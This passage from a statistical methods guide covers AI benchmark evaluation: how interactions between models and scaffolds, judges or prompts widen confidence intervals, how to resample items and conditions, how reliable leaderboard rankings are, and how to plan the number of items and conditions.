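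Other results from the same project show that scoring can easily create an interaction. Llama 4 often discussed several options before giving its final answer. Reading the last answer marker instead of the first raised its BBQ score in one configuration from 76.7% to 93.0%, but made no material difference to the other models' scores. In a test of commercial agent frameworks, a program that looked for a single capital letter mistook the word "I" for an answer. One framework's prompts led to longer replies, so it seemed to trail another by 48 points, but correcting the program reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the raw answers, after a systematic check of different analysis choices had missed it.

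### Why a 0.5% share can hide a 36-point divergence

Gringras attributes 15.1% of the variance in outcomes to the benchmark and only 0.5% to the scaffold, but the scaffold figure is a main effect, averaged over all models and benchmarks. On sycophancy, Opus's loss and Llama's gain under map-reduce largely cancel when averaged, leaving a pooled change of just 0.4 points.

The percentages are also shares of the variance of a single safe-or-unsafe mark. About 74% of all answers were safe, so that variance is about 0.74 × 0.26 × 10,000, or roughly 1,900 squared points. A 0.5% share is about 9 squared points, which corresponds to a typical shift of about 3 points in an average score.

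Two other terms measure how differently models respond to the scaffold. The model-by-scaffold interaction accounts for another 0.5% of the variance, and the part of that interaction that varies by benchmark accounts for about 0.8%. Together they come to about 25 squared points, or a typical effect of 5 points on a single benchmark. Individual effects can be much larger. DeepSeek's scores on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between its best and worst configurations.

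### How to read a reliability of 0.251

Gringras also calculated the reliability of a composite safety score that averages results across the four benchmarks and four configurations. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. That range includes both a score that is useless for telling which models are safer and one that ranks them well, so the result doesn't show that the composite is unreliable.

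The interval is wide because the calculation uses only five models. It excludes Gemini, which lacked valid sycophancy data. Other reasonable analyses gave very different estimates: 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions.

The calculation treats both scaffolds and benchmarks as samples from larger sets. Gringras reports a V_m of about 7 squared points, attributes 58.8% of the random variance to the model-by-benchmark interaction, and projects a reliability of 0.51 for eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks. Together, these figures imply roughly the following components.

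| Component | Variance | Contribution to the error of the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 7 | None (signal) |
| Model by scaffold | 4 | 1 |
| Model by benchmark | 70 | 17 |
| Model by scaffold by benchmark | 38 | 2 |

Most of the error in the composite therefore comes from the choice of benchmarks. With unlimited scaffolds and the same four benchmarks, reliability would rise only to about 0.29. Scaffolds matter much more for a claim about one benchmark. In that case, V_mc is the sum of the model-by-scaffold and three-way components, which is 42, close to the 41 estimated from the sycophancy table.

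Whether the 17 counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Bias, truthfulness, refusals and sycophancy are different properties, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. If the conclusion is about exactly these four benchmarks, averaged over scaffolds, the model-by-benchmark differences are part of the signal, and the same components give a reliability of about 0.88. This estimate is based on five models. Testing more models would improve its precision far more than adding items to the benchmarks, which already have 500 to 817 each.

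## Computing a confidence interval that includes conditions

Evaluators who report a confidence interval for the gap between two models usually calculate it from the paired differences on each item. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that for two models this calculation leads to the same conclusion as repeated-measures analysis of variance, which can compare any number of models.

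If every item ran under one scaffold, such an interval is correct for that scaffold but too narrow for a general claim about which model is better.

### Why coverage falls as items grow

An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value over many repetitions of the study. For a 95% interval, coverage should be 95%.

In the running example, with 400 items and one condition, the item differences have a variance of 2 × (V_mi + V_e) = 3,200. The item-only standard error is therefore √(3,200/400) = 2.83 points, and the 95% interval extends 5.5 points either way. The actual error also includes the interaction, which raises the error variance from 8 to 8 + 2V_mc = 26 and the standard deviation to 5.10 points. The interval contains the true value only when the error is within 5.5 points, or 1.09 standard deviations, which happens 72% of the time if the error is normally distributed.

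| Items | Item-only interval | Interval needed for 95% coverage | Coverage of the item-only interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±11.1 | ±13.9 | 88% |
| 400 | ±5.5 | ±10.0 | 72% |
| 1,600 | ±2.8 | ±8.8 | 46% |
| 6,400 | ±1.4 | ±8.4 | 25% |

Economists have the same problem with data that come in groups, such as pupils within schools. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022) shows that with M observations per group and a correlation of ρ between them, the true variance is 1 + (M − 1)ρ times the usual estimate. In the running example, all the items under one scaffold form a group, and the correlation between their differences is 9/1,609, or less than 0.006. With 1,600 items, even this small correlation makes the true variance about ten times the usual estimate.

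Messing found a similar loss of coverage in a simulation based on 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, which three judges had scored with five prompt wordings. The ordinary 95% interval, calculated from one judge and one wording, had reasonable coverage with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000. If each match is scored yes or no, a spread of about 1.4 percentage points between configurations would explain the drop. With 100 matches, the same spread would lower coverage by only about one percentage point.

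The true value in this simulation was the average over those same three judges and five wordings. The coverage would probably have been a little lower still for a claim about new judges and wordings. Messing's corrected interval accounts for new judges and wordings, so it was wider than necessary for the fixed panel. Its coverage in related simulations was 99% to 100%.

Anand measured how much too narrow the item-only interval is for judged benchmarks. Resampling the items, which Anand describes as what a careful author does today, gave intervals of ±0.34 to ±0.49 points on a 0-to-5 scale. The detectable difference with one judge was 0.58 to 1.24 points, so the intervals were too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8. The factor would be smaller for the six current judges, because the comparison used all nine, including weak and outdated ones. But the comparison also used only 30 items, and the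 factor grows with more items.

Anand's check on pairs with no true difference could not have revealed this problem. Both sets of answers in a pair came from the same system, so a judge that favoured that system would favour both sets equally, and the interaction cancelled.

### Using the spread across conditions

The simplest remedy is to treat each condition as one observation. Suppose an evaluator tests models A and B under four scaffolds, and A's lead is 6, −2, 5 and 3 points. The average lead is 3 and the standard deviation of the four leads is 3.56, so the standard error is 3.56/√4 = 1.78.

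With only four leads, the standard deviation is uncertain, so the multiplier has to be larger than 1.96. It comes from the t distribution with n_c − 1 degrees of freedom and is 3.18 for four conditions. The 95% interval is 3 ± 5.7, or about −2.7 to 8.7. A multiplier of 1.96 would give −0.5 to 6.5, but intervals calculated that way would contain the true value only 86% of the time.

MacKinnon and colleagues describe this approach for grouped data in general and credit it to Ibragimov and Müller. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate variance components or assume that all pairs of models have equally large interactions. For a claim about one model's score, the evaluator can use the same calculation with that model's scores in place of the leads.

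The multiplier is 2.26 for ten conditions, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. If the evaluator had stopped after the first two scaffolds, with leads of 6 and −2, the interval would have been 2 ± 51. That interval is useless in practice, but it is that wide because two observations provide very little information about how much a third might differ.

The interval from −2.7 to 8.7 is still too narrow if all four scaffolds used the same items. If those items happen to suit model A, its lead rises by the same amount under every scaffold, so the spread of the leads does not change. The missing variance is 2V_mi/n_i, which is 3 in the running example with 400 items.

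To estimate it from the data, the evaluator can average A's lead on each item over the conditions and take the variance of these averages across items, S_i². The evaluator also needs S_r², the variance of what remains of each single lead after removing its item average and its condition average. Then

missing variance = S_i² / n_i − S_r² / (n_i × n_c)

In the running example, S_i² would be about 1,700 and S_r² about 2,000, so the result is 4.25 − 1.25 = 3.

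It is better to combine the two half-widths than to add this to the squared standard error, because each part needs its own multiplier. The half-width from the spread is 5.7, and the one from the items is 1.96 × √3 = 3.4. The combined half-width is √(5.7² + 3.4²) = 6.6, which gives an interval from −3.6 to 9.6. If the errors are normally distributed and there are enough items to estimate their part well, the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

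Leaving out the correction matters less as the benchmark grows. With four conditions, the uncorrected interval's coverage is 88% with 100 items, 92% with 400 and 94% with 1,600. An evaluator with a large pool of items can avoid the correction by giving each scaffold its own random sample of items, which both models answer. The model-by-item effects then differ between scaffolds, so the spread includes them.

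### Resampling items and conditions together

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new datasets from the observed one, with replacement, and recalculating the result for each. The 95% confidence interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these results. An evaluator might use this method when there is no convenient formula for the interval, as with a model's rank.

The confidence interval depends heavily on what the evaluator draws. Drawing individual marks treats them as independent, although many share an item or a condition. In the running example, with 400 items and four conditions, drawing A's lead on one item under one condition at a time would give a variance of about 2 instead of the correct 8.75. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) reports an extreme case from 100 million Netflix film ratings, where drawing single ratings understates the part of the variance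 due to films by a factor of about 56,000.

Owen's alternative is to draw items and conditions separately, then keep the marks for every pairing of a drawn item with a drawn condition. If an item is drawn twice, all its marks count twice. To compare models, the evaluator uses the same draws for every model. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) extends the idea to any number of crossed factors, so an evaluator could resample items, scaffolds and judges at once. It uses random weights instead of draws, which makes very large datasets easier to compute on.

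The method is approximate, and McCullagh had already proved that no exact bootstrap exists for data of this kind. With two factors, the method counts the remainder up to three times, so the intervals tend to be slightly too wide. In the running example with ten prompt wordings and 400 items, the standard error would be about 6% too large, which is acceptable.

With two or three conditions, the method fails in the other direction. Owen's formulas imply that it captures only (n_c − 1)/n_c of the condition part of the variance, which is half for two conditions and two thirds for three. The shape of the interval is a bigger problem. With two conditions and unlimited items, a draw can only give the first lead, the second lead or their average, so the interval runs from one observed lead to the other. It contains the true lead only if one observed lead is too high and the other too low, which happens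 half the time. With three conditions, coverage rises to 75%.

Four conditions are still too few for a bootstrap. Resampling the leads of 6, −2, 5 and 3 gives an interval from about −0.3 to 5.5, half as wide as the t interval. Other kinds of bootstrap also have too few distinct samples. MacKinnon and colleagues note that a common version of the wild bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of each group's errors, has only 2^G possible samples for G groups, or 16 for four groups.

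*AfriSyCo* (2026), which studies how follow-up wording changes models' answers to questions in African languages, takes a sensible approach. It has 100 source questions but only three prompt families. For its main intervals, it resamples the questions and treats the prompt families as fixed. It also reports a wider interval that accounts for variation among the families, but calls this a sensitivity analysis and draws no conclusion about unseen prompts.

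### Fitting a statistical model

The evaluator can also fit the mixed model described for pilot studies to the data from all the models and use √(2E) as the standard error of a difference.

The main benefit of including more models is a steadier estimate of V_mc. Two models under four scaffolds provide three degrees of freedom for it, while six models under the same scaffolds provide 15, which lowers the multiplier from 3.18 to 2.13. In the running example with 400 items and four conditions, the interval for a pair would extend about 6 points either way, compared with an average of about 8 for the corrected t interval. However, the evaluator has to assume the interaction is about equally large for every model. If one pair's leads vary much more between scaffolds than the fitted V_mc implies, the t interval is safer for that pair.

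A mixed model includes conditions only if the evaluator adds terms for them. The models that NIST recommends, for example, account for new questions but not new settings. Without the `model:condition` term, a mixed model's confidence interval leaves out the error from how models interact with conditions, just as the simple formula's does.

The components are estimates too, and their errors are lopsided when the true value is close to zero. Anand therefore used a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new datasets from the fitted components and refits the model to each one. Anand also advises replacing 1.96 with a t multiplier when there are very few items. The same applies to conditions, which are usually fewer than the items.

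In a Bayesian model, the final interval reflects the uncertainty in the components. Luettgau and colleagues give an example in which two subject areas serve as the conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got about 47% of 1,257 coding items right and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. Pooling all the items would give a score of about 78%, with an item-only interval of less than a percentage point either way. Their hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two areas' scores, with an interval that includes both.

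As in a small pilot, the prior matters a great deal here. Luettgau and colleagues' prior gives a 95% probability that the standard deviation between areas is less than 0.2 in log-odds, although the two areas differ by about 1.8. An evaluator who used it for three scaffolds with large interactions would probably get too narrow an interval. Hardy and colleagues used a much wider default prior, which could make the interval too wide.

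Luettgau and colleagues also judge whether models differ by whether their separate intervals overlap, and treat complete overlap as evidence that the models are equivalent. This is risky because the separate intervals include variation in the difficulty of items and conditions, which cancels when both models take the same test. The models can therefore differ clearly even when their intervals overlap. Complete overlap may also just mean that there are few data. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) uses a better rule, counting a difference as real only when the interval for the paired difference excludes zero.

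### When there is only one condition

Many evaluators can run only one scaffold or one judge, so they can't estimate V_mc from their own data. They can instead use an estimate from an earlier pilot and add 2V_mc to the squared standard error.

Suppose A leads B by 6 points on 1,600 items under one scaffold. The item-only interval is 3.2 to 8.8. If a pilot estimated V_mc at 9, the variance rises from 2 to 20 and the interval becomes −2.8 to 14.8.

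The borrowed standard deviation is uncertain. Suppose it came from the pilot with six models and five conditions, where its 95% range was 1.8 to 4.9 points. At 1.8, A's lead would still be significant, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.7. At 4.9, the lead would not be significant, because the interval would run from −7.9 to 19.9.

Reporting the break-even value can therefore help. This is the largest standard deviation of the interaction at which the lead would remain significant, here 1.9 points. Readers who know the benchmark can judge whether the interaction with scaffolds is that small, even if they distrust the pilot. For agents, the pooled leaderboard data suggest a standard deviation of about 8 points, so a 6-point lead under one scaffold is weak evidence that A is better in general.

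Borrowing an interaction estimate from a pilot makes sense only if the pilot closely resembles the new evaluation. Messing does this for the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, using an interaction estimated from other runs of the same benchmark.

Without a suitable pilot, the evaluator should say which condition the interval holds for. Starace, for example, resampled GAIA questions separately for each combination of model and scaffold, keeping the three attempts at a question together, so each interval describes one model under one scaffold. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* labels its intervals well by stating that they cover variation between survey respondents but not between repeated runs of the models.

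### Intervals from repeated runs

Some published intervals are even narrower than item-only intervals, because they reflect only how much the score changes when the same items are run again. Messing writes that MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI research skills, report standard errors of this type. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem and warns that the resulting intervals can be too narrow. Messing advises readers to treat all of these as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

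Such intervals are valid for accuracy on exactly those items, but they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of items. In *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.0% over 50 runs on MuSR, a reasoning test with 756 items, with a standard error of 1.0 point. The paper's variance formula implies that reruns alone account for a standard error of about 0.2 points, so an interval based only on reruns would have been about a fifth as wide.

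Adding the scaffold makes the contrast larger. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example ran all 1,600 items five times under one scaffold and A still led by 6 points. If run-to-run noise accounts for 700 of the 1,000 in V_e, the evaluator can compute three intervals from the same data.

| Claim about A's lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| On exactly these items, under this scaffold | 5.2 to 6.8 |
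| On items of this kind, under this scaffold | 3.8 to 8.2 |
| On items of this kind, averaged over scaffolds (V_mc borrowed) | −2.6 to 14.6 |

Each interval is valid for its own claim. But if a reader used the first interval for the third claim, its coverage would be 15%, and more reruns would lower the coverage further.

### Reporting both intervals

An evaluator might object that the widest interval hides a real difference. A company that uses only this scaffold has good evidence that A is better for its purposes, but it might ignore A's lead of about 6 points because the interval runs from −2.6 to 14.6. This mistake can be serious in safety work. If a new version of a model refuses fewer dangerous requests under the scaffold its users have, uncertainty about other scaffolds is no reason to dismiss the decline.

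The objection is correct for claims about a fixed condition. Messing's simulation supports it, because an interval meant for new judges was wider than necessary for a fixed panel. But the objection doesn't justify using the narrow interval for a general claim.

Evaluators should therefore report both intervals, each with the claim it supports. In the example, a report could state that A leads by 6 points under this scaffold (95% interval 3.8 to 8.2), and that the interval for its average lead across scaffolds is −2.6 to 14.6, using a V_mc of 9 from an earlier pilot. If there is room for only one interval beside the headline result, it should match the headline's claim, so "A is better than B" needs the wide interval and "A is better than B in OpenHands" needs only the narrow one.

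## Reading and building a leaderboard

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and its leaderboard shows an interval beside every score. These intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six scaffolds to see how many models can be distinguished by their leaderboard scores. When the models were ranked by their scores under one scaffold, Terminus 2, the published intervals separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs. When Messing widened the intervals to also cover the choice of tasks and the model-by-scaffold interaction, they separated none.

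Messing estimated the standard deviation of the interaction at about 3.5 points. That is close to the running example's 3 points and less than half of the 8 points that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard data suggest. Messing's estimate may be lower because it uses only runs with matching settings. Time limits alone can produce large scaffold effects. When *Benchmarks as Software* moved OpenAI models from OpenAI's own Codex scaffold to Terminus 2, accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, but a larger budget per task closed the gap. The same paper audited the benchmark's 89 tasks, found defects in 28, and released the corrected set as version 2.1.

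### Overlapping intervals

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Suppose both scores have the same standard error, SE. The intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds 2 × 1.96 × SE, or 3.92 SE. But if the errors are independent, the gap is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × SE, or 2.77 SE. Pairing the scores by item can lower that threshold further.

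The right calculation is an interval for the gap itself:

gap ± 1.96 × √(S_d² / n_i + 2V_mc / n_c)

where S_d² is the variance of the paired differences between items. An interval that excludes zero separates the two models.

With Messing's 3.5 points, V_mc is about 12. Under one scaffold, the interaction alone then contributes 1.96 × √24.5, or 9.7 points, to the half-width. Adjacent models on a list of 17 are rarely that far apart, so Messing's conclusion does not depend on the overlap rule. Models several places apart may still be distinguishable.

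### Why the top of the table is the hardest part to read

As developers catch up with one another, V_m falls, and reliability falls with it even if the error stays the same. In the running example with 400 items and one condition, lowering V_m from 36 to 4 cuts reliability from 0.73 to 0.24.

Anand measured this on judged benchmarks by keeping only ten current models, each with its prompt configurations. The table shows the share of score variance due to differences between systems.

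| Item set | All systems | Ten current models |
|---|---|---|
| Screened set | 16.6% | 1.9% |
| MT-Bench | 4.5% | 2.8% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 19.2% | 15.7% |

The screened set lost the most, although Anand had picked its questions for separating systems well. The five systems used for the screening evidently differed in ways that current models don't. Liu and colleagues found something similar on SWE-bench Verified, where some tasks no longer distinguish the top ten submissions. On average, those tasks were better at separating strong from weak systems across the whole leaderboard than the tasks that still distinguish the top ten.

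Anand calculated that a test with one judge would put two neighbouring systems in the true top ten in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time. Three judges barely improved on that. However, these neighbours differ by only 0.010 to 0.013 points on a 0-to-5 scale, a gap few users would care about. Detecting it would take roughly a thousand independent judges, even with unlimited items.

The larger the gap between two models, the less likely a leaderboard is to rank them in the wrong order. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a wrong order is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −gap/√(2E). The running example gives these figures.

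| True gap (points) | 1,600 items, one condition | Unlimited items, one condition | 1,600 items, four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 34% |
| 3 | 25% | 24% | 10% |
| 6 | 9% | 8% | 0.5% |

Even a ranking of fixed systems, which has no interaction term in its error, can fail to distinguish the top systems. Liu and colleagues applied McNemar's test to the top thirty submissions on SWE-bench Verified. For each pair of systems, the test uses only the tasks that exactly one of them solved, and checks whether one system solved significantly more of these than the other. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.545. Neighbours typically had different outcomes on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by just one task. With 61 such tasks, the totals must differ by about 15 tasks, or 3 percentage points, for the difference to be significant.

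The same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs on the full SWE-bench test set, where more tasks and more varied systems both helped. The set has 2,294 tasks, and its submissions score from 0.2% to 52.6%, so neighbours were typically 42 tasks apart.

Dropping the tasks that every leading system solves saves money but does not make the ranking more precise. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty systems on the 209 tasks whose outcomes differed among the top twenty. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the statistical test still did not separate any system from its neighbour in the ranking, because tasks with the same outcome for both systems had never affected the test.

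### Published improvements

Anand also compared the improvements that papers report with the differences their benchmarks can detect. From 227 papers that used language models to compare systems, Anand extracted 60 improvements on scales that could be converted to 0 to 5. The median improvement was 0.28 points. Seventeen of the 60 were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17. All 17 were smaller than the smallest difference MT-Bench can detect with one judge, which is 0.63 points with 30 items and 0.54 with the full 80.

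An improvement smaller than the detectable difference may still be real, but the test alone can't establish that. Anand calculated the detectable difference for systems in general, using the generic scoring instruction and all nine judges. It may be too high for a paper that proposes a new method, because such papers often compare two versions of the same model, and part of the interaction then probably cancels. Still, about 90% of the error variance would have to cancel for a difference of 0.17 points to be significant.

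A detectable difference measured on one benchmark may not hold on another. If the values for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard at their full lengths applied to all 60 improvements, 60% to 73% of them would fall below the threshold. Anand treats that range as an upper bound because most of the improvements come from one-off tests whose errors nobody has measured, many papers use more than 30 items, and a benchmark's own scoring template may be more precise than the generic one.

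Of 53 published improvements in win rate, 37 were smaller than the difference detectable with one judge, and 27 were smaller than the difference detectable with two. This comparison has the same limitation, because the thresholds come from Anand's own questions, judges and fixed opponent, while the papers used their own. The 17 results on MT-Bench are therefore the best evidence in the audit, although they are few and cover only one benchmark.

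### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can take advantage of the error by submitting several variants of a model and publishing only the highest score. If K variants are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected inflation is

expected inflation = E[max(Z_1, …, Z_K)] × σ

where the Z values are independent standard normal variables and σ is the standard deviation of the error in one score. The first factor grows slowly, from 0.56 for two variants to 1.54 for ten and 2.00 for 27. The table applies it to the running example with 1,600 items.

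| Variants submitted | One condition (points) | Four conditions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| 27 | 6.3 | 3.3 |

With unlimited items and one condition, the best score of 27 would still be 6.0 points too high. Variants of one model usually share some strengths and weaknesses, which lowers these figures. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the 6.3-point overestimate falls to 4.5 points.

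The number 27 comes from Singh and colleagues, who documented in 2025 that Meta had tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and published only the highest score. Messing used the 4,676 Arena matches from the coverage simulation to estimate how much such a strategy could raise a score. The gains are in points on the Elo scale, which rates competitors in pairwise contests. A 56-point lead corresponds to winning about 58% of the time.

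| Scoring method | Gain on the 4,676 matches | Projected gain at 3,464 votes per model |
|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One judge, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges and five prompts, averaged | 32 | 7 |

The median model in this sample had 163 matches, compared with 3,464 votes at launch on the live leaderboard. More votes remove most of the gain under human voting, but only about a quarter of it under a single judge and prompt. The rest comes from the choice of judge and prompt, which extra votes don't change.

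The projection of 41 is probably too high for a leaderboard where one fixed judge scores every submission. Messing attributes the largest part of the judge and prompt noise to the judges' main effects, which a developer can exploit only by choosing the judge, and a lenient fixed judge helps all the variants alike. The projection of 7 seems too low if the ranking has to hold for other judges. Vote sampling alone would leave 6.9 (32 × √(163/3,464)), and using three judges and five prompts should add some error that more votes can't remove. Chatbot Arena uses human votes, so the first row applies to Meta's variants.

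Testing many variants and releasing the best one is ordinary product development, and part of the winner's lead may be real. But the published score is misleading because it also reflects luck. A leaderboard can correct the score by retesting the chosen variant on fresh items under different conditions. A retest with the same judge would remove the luck with items but keep the luck with the judge. The leaderboard can also report how many variants each developer tried.

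The same arithmetic applies when nobody tries to exploit it. Suppose ten companies each submit one model, and all ten models are equally good. With 1,600 items under one condition, the leader will score about 4.9 points above the group's average.

### Adjusted rankings

Some researchers have tried to remove such advantages statistically. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face ran public models on six benchmarks. They divided the variance in scores among the benchmark and the model's architecture, contributor and deployment type. Deployment type mostly describes how developers trained or adapted the model after its initial training.

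Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 43.1% of the variance. These differences cancel out in a ranking because every model takes the same six tests. The contributor accounted for 8.6%, compared with 4.2% for architecture and 1.9% for deployment type. A contributor here is a group of submissions with a similar origin, so its share reflects training data, tuning methods and documentation as well as the people involved. Whether this share counts as error depends on the claim. Someone comparing architectures would want to remove it, but someone choosing a model benefits from good training data whoever supplied it. The analysis has no term for prompts or scoring rules, so it can't show how much the ranking depends on them.

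The researchers then re-ranked the models by an estimate of general ability that accounts for model size, deployment type and contributor. The two rankings were similar overall (rank correlation 0.86), and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the original top 1% stayed in that group. If both rankings followed bell curves with that correlation, about half would have stayed.

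In *AI Cartography*, Hardy and colleagues interpret this turnover as sensitivity to noise at the top. That is plausible, because the highest scores in a large pool are the most likely to have benefited from luck. But the adjustment also changes what the ranking measures. A model that leads because its contributor tunes models exceptionally well may lose its place even if its score is accurate. The turnover therefore shows that membership in the top 1% depends heavily on the ranking method, but it does not show which ranking is right.

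Comparing the rankings with outside results is a better test. In their study of agents, Hardy and colleagues used pooled data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate each model's general effect, separate from its scaffolds and its strengths on individual benchmarks. They compared both this estimate and the model's plain average score with results from four other benchmarks. To avoid counting the same tasks twice, they removed the matching part of the leaderboard before comparing it with SWE-bench Verified or τ²-bench. The table gives Kendall's τ with 95% intervals.

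| Outside benchmark | Models in common | Average score | Estimated model effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | 7 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 0.84) | 0.71 (0.15 to 0.93) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7 | 0.52 (−0.17 to 0.87) | 0.81 (0.36 to 0.95) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.57 (0.31 to 0.75) | 0.77 (0.60 to 0.87) |
| τ²-bench Core (customer service) | 6 | 0.33 (−0.52 to 0.85) | 0.87 (0.38 to 0.98) |

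The average τ over the four was 0.789 for the estimated effects and 0.463 for the average scores. Ignoring ties, the estimated effects put about 89% of pairs in the same order as the outside benchmark, and the average scores about 73%. The average scores probably did worse because many models ran under only some of the scaffolds, so a model that ran under a good one got a higher average.

The estimated effects did better on all four benchmarks, and leaving out any single model never reversed that. But three of the comparisons use six or seven models, and the interval for the improvement includes or touches zero on every benchmark. Several models also appear in more than one comparison, so the four results are not independent. The adjustment is promising, and a leaderboard could publish the adjusted results beside the raw scores. Hardy and colleagues warn that the order of many neighbouring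 models remains close to 50/50 even after the adjustment.

### What a leaderboard should publish

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of models by conditions, with the mark for every item. Readers can then calculate paired differences, estimate V_mc and check any ranking. SWE-bench publishes the outcome of every task, so Liu and colleagues could do their audit without running a model. They had to match names by hand, though, because some entries use claude-sonnet-4 and others use claude-4-sonnet for the same model. They recommend separate, machine-readable fields for the model, the scaffold and the version.

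For a grid of models and harnesses, Zhang and colleagues suggest reporting the size of the interaction and the number of times two models switch order between harnesses. Their grid of three models and three harnesses had six reversals in nine comparisons. Three equally good models would average 4.5 reversals by chance, so the count should be compared with that baseline. An estimate of V_mc with its uncertainty is more informative than the count, and readers can use it in the formula for a gap.

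Leaderboard builders should also report the testing conditions. Zhang and colleagues propose a harness card that lists the tools, context handling, retry rules, output checks, and limits on steps, time and permissions. For judged benchmarks, the card should name each judge and its version. In Anand's audit, about 91% of papers named the judge, but only 39% gave a version and 20% reported whether they had repeated the evaluation. The builders should also explain how they chose the conditions and which others they considered possible.

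A leaderboard's operator can't always find out every setting. Epoch AI's *terminal bench* page warns that some agent tools adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can neither see nor correct. Such a tool can still appear in a ranking of systems, with that setting marked as unknown.

Time and output limits can affect one model more than another. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gave every task an eight-hour limit so that leading models would rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes reached the time limit or its output limit, and it used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Users can also tell from the benchmark's version number when old scores stop being comparable. The project changes the first number for new tasks or different limits, which requires running every model again, and the second when the existing answers only need to be marked again.

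Groups of tied entries describe the evidence better than single ranks. Liu and colleagues form them by going down the list and comparing each entry with the leader of the current group. An entry joins the group unless it differs significantly from the leader, in which case it starts the next group. On SWE-bench Verified, this method produced three groups in the top thirty.

| Group | Tasks solved, of 500 | Submissions |
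|---|---|---|
| 1 | 382 to 396 | 8 |
| 2 | 362 to 378 | 12 |
| 3 | 352 to 359 | 10 |

The boundaries between groups are partly arbitrary. The last entry in the first group and the first entry in the second differ by four tasks, too few for the test to separate them, and correcting for the number of tests merges the three groups into two. Placing two systems in the same group also doesn't prove that they are equal. A leaderboard should therefore print its grouping rule and let readers look up the interval for the difference between any two systems.

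These groups rank systems. If we ranked models instead, the top thirty would probably form a single group. They span 8.8 points, and based on Messing's V_mc from Terminal-Bench, two models under one scaffold would have to differ by at least 9.7 points to fall in separate groups. Borrowing that value from another benchmark is risky, but the submissions also used different scaffolds, which makes the real error larger.

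Hardy and colleagues recommend calculating a separate ranking, with its own reliability, for each kind of claim. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard shows how these rankings can differ. It lists the agent (the scaffold) and the model in separate columns, and two of the leading models each appear under two scaffolds.

| Model | In its developer's own scaffold | In Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% |
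| Claude 5 Fable | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |

A ranking of systems can include all four entries, and a buyer choosing between the two companies' products would compare 83.4 with 83.1. These scores are tied, given the printed margins of about 2 points. A ranking of models can use only the Terminus 2 results, because Terminus 2 is the only scaffold in the table that both models share. Claude leads by 2.2 points on it, but separating the models would take 9.7 points once the interaction from version 2.0 is included, so they are tied in this ranking too.

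## Planning how many items and conditions to use

Before running a planned test, an evaluator can find out whether it could separate two models. With variance components from a pilot study, the error formula gives the smallest gap between models that the design can detect. The evaluator can also use the formula to compare ways of spending a budget, such as adding items, adding conditions or repeating runs.

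### Checking whether the target is within reach

Suppose an evaluator in the running example wants to detect a gap of 5 points. The detectable difference is 1.96 × √(2E), so E can be at most 5² / (2 × 1.96²), or 3.25. The interaction contributes 9/n_c to E, however many items there are. This is 9 with one condition and 4.5 with two, so neither design can detect a 5-point gap. With three conditions, it is 3, which leaves 0.25 for all the other error.

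For any target gap, the number of conditions must satisfy

n_c > 2 × 1.96² × V_mc / gap²

If the target is a reliability R instead of a gap, n_c must exceed (V_mc/V_m) × R/(1 − R). In the running example, a reliability of 0.9 also requires at least three conditions.

Both formulas assume that averaging over n_c conditions divides the interaction variance by n_c. Anand tested this by grouping judges at random into panels of two or three and treating each panel's average as a single judge. The interaction variance between panels was 0.93 to 1.11 times the predicted value, with a median of 1.01.

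### Allowing for power

Three conditions are still too few for most purposes. If the true gap is 5 points and the test can only just detect a measured gap of 5 points, the measured gap will fall short about half the time, and the evaluator will miss a real difference.

Many researchers plan for 80% power. The true gap must then be 0.84 standard errors above the significance threshold, because a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean only 20% of the time. The multiplier becomes 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, so E can be at most 5² / (2 × 2.80²), or 1.59. With five conditions, the interaction alone contributes 1.8, so the evaluator needs at least six conditions.

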